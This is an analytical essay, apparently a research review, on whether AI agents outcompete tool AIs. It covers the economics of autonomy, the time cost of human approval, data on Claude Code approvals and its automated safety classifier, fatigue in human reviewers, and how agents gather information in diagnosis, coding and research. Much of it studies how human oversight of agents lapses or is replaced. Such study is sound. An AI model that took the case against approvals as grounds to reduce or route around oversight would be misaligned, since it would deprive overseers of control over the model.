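In one example, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes half of an adviser's available time. If AI is autonomous, a computer running it can produce 0.85 units of output alone, so renting one costs 0.85 units. One AI can advise two people who can't solve any problems without help, and together they produce 1.7 units. After the firm pays 0.85 for the AI, each person earns 0.425. If AI can only advise, there are more computers than people can use, so the rent falls to zero and each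 person earns 0.85, twice as much.

With autonomous AI, a firm can put someone who can solve 95% of problems in charge of about 13 AI agents and bring that person in only when the agents get stuck. After paying for the agents, the firm has about 1.33 units left for the person's wage, compared with the 0.95 the person could produce alone. A rule against autonomous AI prevents this arrangement and may also leave the expert competing with AI to give advice.

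Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more computing power than people can use for advice. Output is higher with autonomous AI because it can use the surplus, which would sit idle if AI could only advise. This is close to the superset argument applied to an economy, and it has similar weaknesses. Ide and Talamàs assume that a failed attempt produces nothing but does no damage, and that AI is equally capable whether or not it is autonomous. They also assume that there are always more problems to work on, so nobody becomes unemployed.

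Their results do not imply that agents always replace tools. In this example, when the AI can solve 85% of problems, firms use it both to work alone and to advise people, and both uses survive competition. When it can solve only 42.5%, firms use it to attempt problems but not to give advice. With the same numbers, they would use this weaker AI as an adviser if autonomy were impossible, so agents do displace tools in this case. This happens because computing power is worth more when AI works alone.

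### From lower cost to displacement

A firm with lower costs does not automatically drive out its rivals. Suppose customers pay $70 for the task in the earlier example, and undetected errors cost too little to matter. A firm using agents makes about $40 on each task and a firm using tools makes $9, so both can stay in business. The tool firm loses money only if the price falls below $61, which will happen if other firms with agents enter the market and compete for its customers. Ide and Talamàs assume this competition from the start, with many identical firms that all earn zero profit.

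Demirer and colleagues also include firms that leave the market. In the economy-wide part of their model, all firms choose the same arrangement of work before learning how well AI performs for them. Each firm then stays open only if the value of its output covers its wage bill, so firms where AI performs poorly close. Because the survivors organized their work in the same way as the firms that closed, this competition favors firms where AI performs well but doesn't favor agents over tools.

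A tool firm whose prices are falling can also switch to agents, in which case the firm survives but its old way of working disappears. Switching is easy if it means changing a setting in a product the firm already uses. It is harder if the firm has to rearrange jobs to create longer chains, and firms that cannot do so may close even though they can buy the same AI.

The company that sells the agent may take the gain instead. In the example, the firm pays $8 for computing but would use the agent at any price up to $38.80. If one supplier controlled the only good agent and charged close to that amount, the firm would save almost nothing and could not undercut its competitors. Competition among suppliers therefore matters as much as competition among the firms that use agents. The saving may also be too small to matter if the task is a minor part of the final product, or if a slower stage limits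 how much the firm can sell.

None of the three models has firms that use tools compete with firms that use agents in a market where errors can go undetected. This omission could change the result. Suppose an undetected error costs $5,000. The total cost per task is then $130.20 with the agent and $86 with the tool. But if customers bear the cost of undetected errors and cannot tell which firm makes more of them, they compare only prices. The agent firm can charge $35, while the tool firm must charge $61 to cover its costs, so customers choose the agent firm even though the tool would cost them less overall.

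## What does waiting for human approval cost, and what does it buy?

When a person has to approve an agent's actions, the agent has to wait, and the person spends time that could go to other work. But the person may catch a mistake before it does damage. The economic argument's claim about speed mainly concerns the agent's waiting time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this waiting can slow the agent down.

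### Amdahl's law

Suppose approvals take a share h of the total time a job needs, and engineers make everything else s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

As s grows, (1 − h) ÷ s shrinks toward zero, so the speedup approaches 1/h but never exceeds it. In Gwern's trading example, h is 0.5, so the speed can at most double. If approvals took a tenth of the total time, the limit would be a tenfold speedup.

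The law also gives the benefit of removing approvals altogether. The job then takes 1 − h of its former time, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h). *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* puts the gain from eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time at no more than 10%, but the correct figure is about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11. The difference is larger for longer steps. Eliminating one that takes half the time raises output by 100%, not 50%.

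A fast agent may save little time overall if the rest of the job takes as long as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents in chip design, gives the example of a project in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. If AI does this part 20 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.235. The gain is larger if agents also speed up testing and debugging.

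The number of approvals matters as much as whether there are any. Suppose a job has ten steps that take the agent one minute each, and each approval takes two minutes. The table shows the total time for this agent and for one ten times faster.

| | Approval after every step | One approval at the end | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute per step | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Six seconds per step | 21 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

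Approving every step makes the job take three times as long with the slower agent and 21 times as long with the faster one. This supports Gwern's claim that the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. But a single approval at the end still has a person approve the work, and it saves 18 of the 20 minutes that the faster agent spends waiting.

The final approval may well take longer than two minutes, since the reviewer must check ten steps instead of one. If it took ten minutes, the faster agent would need 11 minutes in total, which is still about half the time it needs with ten separate approvals.

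### How many agents can one person supervise?

These calculations assume that the person and the agent take turns and that nothing else happens in the meantime. In practice, a person can start a second agent while the first is running. The delay on each task may then stay the same while the number of tasks finished in a day goes up.

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". If an agent runs for r minutes between approvals and then needs a minutes of attention, one person can keep this many agents busy:

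(r + a) ÷ a

If each agent runs for one minute at a time and needs two minutes of a person's attention per run, one person can supervise 1.5 agents. If the runs last 45 minutes and still need two minutes of attention, that person can supervise 23.5 agents, almost 16 times as many, while working equally hard.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that two agents never need help at the same moment. Olsen and Goodrich add that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. There may also be too few separate tasks for every agent to have one.

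*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. It attributes this to a gap between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. For example, if an agent could safely run for 45 minutes but its operator checks it every five, and each check takes two minutes, the operator can supervise only 3.5 agents.

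Programmers who work this way report running well under 23 agents at once. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) runs between three and eight in parallel. If each agent needs two minutes of attention at a time, the formula implies that each run lasts between four and 14 minutes. *ParallelPilot* (2026) draws on a study of 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. They had to divide up the work, decide what each agent needed to know, monitor progress and recall where each task stood after an interruption.

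This kind of supervision can be tiring. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, and the best predictor of mental fatigue was how much oversight a worker's AI required, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the same research as evidence that AI was making workers more exhausted rather than more productive. The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may also have AI that needs more oversight.

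Whether delay or throughput matters more depends on the work. In high-frequency trading, any human approval takes too long. For a report due tomorrow, it makes little difference whether the agent finishes in one minute or 21, and the employer pays mainly for the reviewer's attention. Suppose the report needs ten approvals, and each takes two minutes because the reviewer reads for 15 seconds but doesn't notice the request right away. The approvals delay the report by 20 minutes but use only two and a half minutes of the reviewer's time, which costs $2.50 at $60 an hour.

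Faster agents can also take on bigger jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point using Gustafson's law, which was a reply to Amdahl's law and holds that people with more computing power tend to solve larger problems instead of the same problem faster. At six seconds per step, a hundred-step job takes ten minutes, and a two-minute approval at the end adds 20%, whereas the same approval tripled the time for the ten-step job. However, *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this argument only to routine work. In its model, part of every task consists of new decisions that a person has to make one after another, and extra agents don't speed these up.

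### How people use approvals in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on how often people intervene. It measures "turns" in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If an agent runs for that long and again needs two minutes of attention, one person could keep about 1.4 agents busy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. So the earlier figure of 23.5 agents applies to very rare turns, at least among interactive sessions in early 2026.

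The increase was smooth across model releases. From this, Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. *Fan-Out Revisited* describes a similar gap between a robot's ability and its operator's estimate of it. But turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a better model may finish the same task sooner, and the mix of users kept changing.

The study also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

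The combination suggests that experienced users had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something seemed wrong. This changes the Amdahl's law calculation, because approval delays every step, including the correct ones, while an interruption adds delay only when the person thinks there is a problem. Interrupting works only if the person is watching and the action can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible.

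The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users don't show how a typical person learns to trust an agent, and people who found it unreliable probably gave up long before 750 sessions. The experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. Anthropic adds that programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, and that the same shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

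The agent can also decide when to involve a person. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Answering such questions takes less of the user's time than approving every step, provided the agent recognizes when it needs help. Anthropic did not establish that Claude Code asked at the right moments.

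Many agents outside Claude Code have also run only briefly between human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review it needs. In a test the paper cites, two systems' unaided accuracy differed by just 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability.

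### What do the approvals catch?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve individual actions. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's workspace. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

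Anthropic's main reason was that users were no longer reading the requests. Users approved 97% of requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since nearly all of the commands may have been safe. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste but seldom has a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. The comparison does suggest that people have more to contribute when they review a plan.

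Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

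The testers caught six commands that the automated check missed. Adding human approval to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%, and 110 commands would have passed both.

These results are striking, but Anthropic had an interest in them. It built the automated check, chose the tests, and earns more when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, and they worked in a test environment where a destructive command could not hurt them. A programmer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The experiment covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the results do not show how often the automated check blocks harmless commands.

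Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the damage in each and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

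The same problem affects the figure most relevant to the economic argument. Among business customers, users of the automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review. Keen and productive programmers may have switched first. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the additional changes were useful. The figure is therefore better evidence that approvals slow programmers down than it is of the size of the slowdown.

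Other researchers have found signs of inattentive approval without using Anthropic's data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Because the study examined only reports of problems, it cannot show how many other problems users prevented.

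*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. More time for each approval might not have helped.

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

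| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in Turan's simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports that assumption, but they caught only 17% of dangerous commands even at the beginning of a session, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. The percentages that get through are high partly because the guard performed poorly on such hard cases.

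### How many actions should a person review?

A firm that can't review everything well has to decide how much to leave unreviewed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple model of this decision. Let u be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and d the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The average cost per action is:

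c × (1 − u) + d × u × (1 + βu)

The first part is the cost of reviewing. The second is the harm, which increases faster than u because an unreviewed mistake can lead to others. The number β measures how strongly mistakes spread this way.

To find the cheapest value of u, take the derivative of the cost and set it to zero:

−c + d + 2βdu = 0, so u = (c − d) ÷ (2βd)

The curve bends upward, so this is a minimum. If d is greater than c, the answer is negative and the firm should review everything. If d is no greater than c ÷ (1 + 2β), the answer is at least 1 and it should review nothing. A mixture costs least only when d is between these two values.

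In the next table, a review costs $1, which is about a minute of work at $60 an hour. The value of β is 1.5, as in Darapaneni and colleagues' illustration.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost per action at that share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.30 | 78% | $0.73 | $0.75 |
| $0.40 | 50% | $0.85 | $1.00 |
| $0.80 | 8% | $0.99 | $2.00 |
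| $1.20 | 0% | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Reviewing everything costs $1 per action in every row. The exact optimum saves at most 15 cents over the better of the two extremes, but choosing the wrong extreme can triple the cost. The important decision is therefore whether to class an action as harmless or harmful.

Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy is not worthwhile even when the expected harm is less than the cost of a review, but their formula favors it in the first row of the table. They also give 78% as the best unreviewed share when the harm is a third of the review cost. The formula gives 78% when the harm is 30% of the review cost, and 67% when it is exactly a third.

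They say that nobody has measured the numbers in the formula, but there is some evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding agents, in which 78 test sessions contained 52 errors. A statistical model predicted the timing of errors better when it took earlier errors in the session into account, and the same was true of failures in a second collection of 950 agent runs. Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. A hard task could also produce several errors without any of them causing the next.

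The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake, which makes human approval look better than it is. If the reviewer catches only a share k of the harm, and missed mistakes spread just as unreviewed ones do, the first few reviews at a firm that currently reviews nothing save k × d × (1 + 2β) each. With an expected harm of $0.80, a perfect reviewer would save $3.20 per review. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harm, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, would save only $0.44 but cost $1. The reviewer would have to catch at least 31% of the harm to be worth paying.

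An automated check that caught 89% would save $2.85 at first. If it cost one cent per action, the firm should use it on everything. By this formula, checking every action is worthwhile once the check is cheap and reliable enough, but the formula leaves out the cost of blocking harmless actions by mistake.

It also treats all actions as equally risky. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each kind of action whether it needs human approval, and always sending some, such as decisions that affect a person's legal rights, to a human.

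### Where to put the checks

A firm that wants fewer approvals has several ways to get them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes three:

- The user approves a plan, and the agent carries it out without asking about each step.
- The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where mistakes can't damage anything else. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly.
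- Software estimates the risk of each action and asks the user only about the dangerous ones.

It concluded that only the last method could offer both few interruptions and high security, but found in May 2026 that no commercial product had adopted it. Anthropic's automated check, which became the default three months later, is close to this method.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing results does not reliably reveal an agent's errors and testing in advance cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do. Several studies cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that agents performed better with a person in the loop than alone.

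A user can supervise an agent during a run without approving every step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated in *When Should Users Check?* where checks save the most time overall. When a check reveals a problem, the user has to look back through the steps since the last check to find the first error, then have the agent redo everything after it. A check in the middle of a task takes time but limits how much work has to be redone because of an early error.

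In a test of the method, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks at the calculated points, participants finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The benefit depended on when the error happened. Checks along the way cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

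Every run in this comparison contained an error. Zhou and colleagues placed the checks assuming a level of accuracy at which about a third of real runs would have no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only have added time. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller.

The calculations also show that agents need fewer checks as they improve. For a 16-step image-editing task, the user should check almost every step if the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. At 99%, a single check at the end is best, because the agent then has an 85% chance of completing the whole task correctly. Faster agents also need fewer checks, because they can redo spoiled work more quickly. As agents become faster and more accurate, each intermediate check is therefore less useful and, by Amdahl's law, takes up a larger share of the total time.

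This applies only if the agent can redo the work. Zhou and colleagues counted only time, and they suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by a group of AI safety researchers, takes a similar position. It describes approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing those requirements as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on.

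For the economic argument, the important comparison is between these arrangements and no human approval. With the faster agent, a competitor that requires no human approval finishes the ten-step job in one minute. A firm that approves only the plan and the result, at two minutes each, takes five minutes, plus ten seconds if an automated check takes one second per step. A firm that approves every step takes 21 minutes.

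Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against approving every step, but a much weaker one against a few well-placed approvals. The evidence from Claude Code also suggests that approving every step may catch little. A rival that is four minutes faster wins business only if customers care more about those minutes than about the mistakes a reviewer would catch. In high-frequency trading they do, so firms accept the risk of a runaway loss like Knight Capital's in 2012. A company that takes a week to decide whether to accept a finished design has little reason to care about four minutes.

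## Do systems that gather their own information do better?

Gwern argues that agents give better answers than tools because an agent can detect that information is missing and find it, while a tool that works from a fixed data set is limited to that data. Whether he is right depends on how much choosing what information to gather improves the answers, and on whether a system has to be an agent to make that choice.

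### The threshold problem

Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within 0.001, the lowest concentration at which a compound works. Concentrations run from 0 to 1, and each test shows only whether the compound works at one concentration.

After n tests at random concentrations, the nearest test on either side of the cut-off is about 1/n away on average, so the chemist needs about 1,000 tests to locate the cut-off to within about 1/1,000. A better method is to test 0.5 first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests reduce it to 1/1,024.

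When a system chooses the examples it learns from, the number it needs to reach an error of ε can fall from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, that means about 20 examples instead of about a million. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes this result from a survey of active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such systems. Gwern acknowledges that the result applies to a toy problem.

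The saving depends on finding questions that split the possibilities evenly. Suppose one of 1,000 components is faulty and an engineer can test only one at a time. A negative result rules out a single component, so the engineer needs about 500 tests on average, regardless of the order. A rare disease that only one test can detect presents the same difficulty.

Unreliable answers also reduce the saving. If the chemist's tests each give the wrong answer 20% of the time, the chemist can repeat each test 15 times and accept the majority answer. The search then takes 150 tests and succeeds at least 95% of the time.

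The chemist needs far more tests if answers become less reliable near the cut-off, as they often do in biology. If a test is right only 50.1% of the time, the chemist must repeat it nearly 700,000 times to be 95% sure of the answer. If a test's accuracy above 50% shrinks in proportion to its distance from the cut-off, the number of tests grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Choosing each test still requires fewer tests than random testing, but neither method is practical.

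### Asking in batches

Halving the interval requires a new decision after every test, which is slow if a person has to approve each one. But the chemist can also run several evenly spaced tests at once, look at the results, and then choose the next group:

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Going from one round to two achieves about 95% of the possible saving. This suggests a strong reply to the claim that systems do better when they gather their own information. A tool can propose a batch of questions, a person can approve the whole batch, and the tool can use the results to propose the next batch.

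Statisticians have proved a similar result for "bandit" problems, in which the trials themselves have a cost. A clinic, for example, might have K treatments with unknown average benefits and T patients to treat. Its regret is the total benefit it loses compared with giving everyone the best treatment. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, study what happens when the clinic has to divide the patients into M batches and can learn from a batch only after treating everyone in it. They give a method whose expected regret is at most:

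L × √K × T^(1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1−M)))

Here L stands for factors that grow only with powers of the logarithms of K and T. With no limit on the number of batches, the best guarantee that holds for any set of treatments is of order √K × T^(1/2). The exponent approaches 1/2 very quickly as M rises. The last column of this table shows the effect for 50,000 patients, leaving out L and √K:

| Batches | Exponent | T raised to the exponent |
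|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1,357 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 484 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 321 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 224 |

The number of batches needed to come within logarithmic factors of the best guarantee therefore grows only with log log T. In base 2, log log T is about 4 for 50,000 patients and 5 for four billion. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same number of batches, even if it adjusts their sizes along the way.

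In each batch except the last, Gao and colleagues' method gives every remaining treatment to the same number of patients, then drops the treatments that are clearly worse. Everyone in the last batch gets the treatment with the best average result so far. With four batches and 50,000 patients, a clinic would review the results after about 320, 5,700 and 24,300 patients. In a simulation of 50,000 choices among three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others with 0.5, the four-batch method performed nearly as well as a standard method that updates after every choice.

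The theorem requires each option's results to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, with normally distributed noise or something similar. No option's average may fall short of the best one's by more than √K. The schedule also depends on knowing the total number of trials in advance.

The guarantee is also for the worst case. When one option is clearly better, a fully adaptive method has much lower regret, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to log T is enough to match its regret up to a constant factor. The natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, so this still requires far fewer approvals than approving each of the 50,000 steps separately. But *Batched bandit problems* (2015) points out that clinical trials often have many fewer batches than log T, so the limit does increase their regret.

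A more basic restriction is that every option must be available from the start. If each web page contains the link to the next, following ten links takes ten rounds, no matter how many pages someone can open at once. Research often works like this, because one answer determines which questions can be asked next.

### What AlphaGo gained from self-play

Gwern's main example of a system that benefits from producing its own data is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Gwern explains that a collection of expert games contains few examples of what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A program that plays its own games can try such moves and learn what follows. Its games also concentrate on positions that arise from good play, which would be extremely rare among randomly generated boards.

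However, when AlphaGo began to generate positions by playing against itself, its training also began to reward winning instead of matching a human's move. The improvement therefore does not show how much the choice of positions contributed by itself. Go is also an unusually favorable case, because a computer can apply the rules exactly and losing a practice game does almost no harm. Few businesses can simulate their customers that accurately.

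### Diagnosing patients by asking

Medicine is a more realistic test, because doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A system sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and reveals findings only when asked. The benchmark also estimates what the tests would cost in an American hospital.

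OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right and spent $7,850 per case, while the older GPT-4o got 49.3% right and spent $2,745. Models that spent more on tests generally did better, but stronger models may also reason better about the results, so this comparison does not show how much the tests themselves helped.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then kept o3 and changed how it chose its questions. They had the model play a panel of five doctors. One kept a list of likely diagnoses, another argued against the leading diagnosis, and another objected to tests that were poor value. In one configuration, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly for about $2,400 per case. Better choices thus cut the cost by about 70% without reducing accuracy.

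In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 suspected an antibiotic, spent $3,431 on a workup that included a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and spent $795.

Twenty-one physicians who took the same test were right 19.9% of the time. But they were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they could not use search engines, books or colleagues' advice, so the result is weak evidence that AI gathers information better than the people who would normally do it.

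Nori and colleagues also used SDBench to test asking in batches. On the 56 most recent cases, they compared a panel that made one request at a time with a panel that could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at once. Both diagnosed 83.9% of the cases correctly, but batching raised the average cost from $3,991 to $5,084. As in the chemist's problem, fewer rounds meant more tests. With only 56 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy.

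### When somebody else gathers the facts

A tool does not usually have to work from two sentences, because a person can collect information for it. An agent that asks its own questions therefore has to compete with a tool that receives a full set of notes. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, compared these situations using 1,000 cases from the same journal. In one version, the model received everything the patient could report and every test result. In the other, it started with one sentence and could make up to 50 requests. The table gives the share of diagnoses that were at least partially correct for five of the seven models:

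| Model | Receives the full case | Asks its own questions | Receives GLM's questions and the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

All seven models did much worse when they had to ask for information. GLM 5.3 Flash asked the most useful questions. The other models did better with its conversations than with their own, and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled. Asking good questions and interpreting the answers are therefore partly separate skills, so a model that is bad at asking can still be a good tool for someone who asks better questions.

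However, the comparison favors the full case. It reflects the judgment of the patient's doctors, and some of the tests they ordered nearly give the diagnosis away. A model that requested a test the doctors had not performed was told only that the result was unavailable, so it got no credit for a good idea they had missed. Ravenda and colleagues add that larger reasoning models still need testing.

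Other studies also find that models struggle to gather information by asking for it. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that success fell by about 20% on average when models had to obtain the evidence themselves. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compared a conversation with a written intake summary on 333 tasks and found that the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate in conversation, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 29.4%. The two versions also presented information differently, so questioning may not explain the whole difference.

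Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, took 181 cases that GPT-5.5 could diagnose with complete information and made the model request facts one at a time. Its accuracy rose with more requests, from 18.8% after one to 33.1% after three and 52.5% after twelve. But about a quarter of its requests asked for facts it already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case file. Offering the model a menu of possible requests did not raise its accuracy.

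Ling then let GPT-5.5 see the completed case, without the diagnosis, and pick out the most useful facts. With just one of these facts, its accuracy was 55.8%, higher than after it had made twelve requests of its own. This shows how much one good question can help, but it is not a fair standard for a model or a doctor, because nobody can choose questions with hindsight.

Systems that gather their own information also need to use it well. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on a version of Twenty Questions. Models that asked more informative questions usually guessed correctly more often, but some that asked equally informative questions had quite different success rates because some used the answers better than others.

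### Running code to check a guess

A programming agent can often get information by running a program to see whether it works. *ExecCritic* (2026) measured how much this helps GPT-5.6 fix software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, feedback from AI-written tests raised the model's success rate from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the rate rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%.

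The quality of the tests was the main limitation. GPT-5.6 solved 89.7% of the first set and 73.4% of the second when it had feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer would not normally have. A bad test can mislead the agent into satisfying the wrong requirement. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) also reports that running code has limited benefits for repairs, although coding agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in the 7,745 records it examined.

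### Choosing research experiments

Experiments are expensive, so choosing the right one can save a lot of money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and modeling human preferences. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the tested model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful AI chip.

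Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The best human attempt on each task became the standard, and a model's score is the computing time that attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model scores 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The score covers seven tasks because the model refused one. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

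This result is much better than the medical studies would suggest. One possible reason is that TasteVal gives the researcher a clear score after almost every experiment, whereas a patient's answer does not show whether the question was good. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

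The best human researchers were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model rarely repeated an experiment. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can pick one worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing that, because the model has to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers are experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

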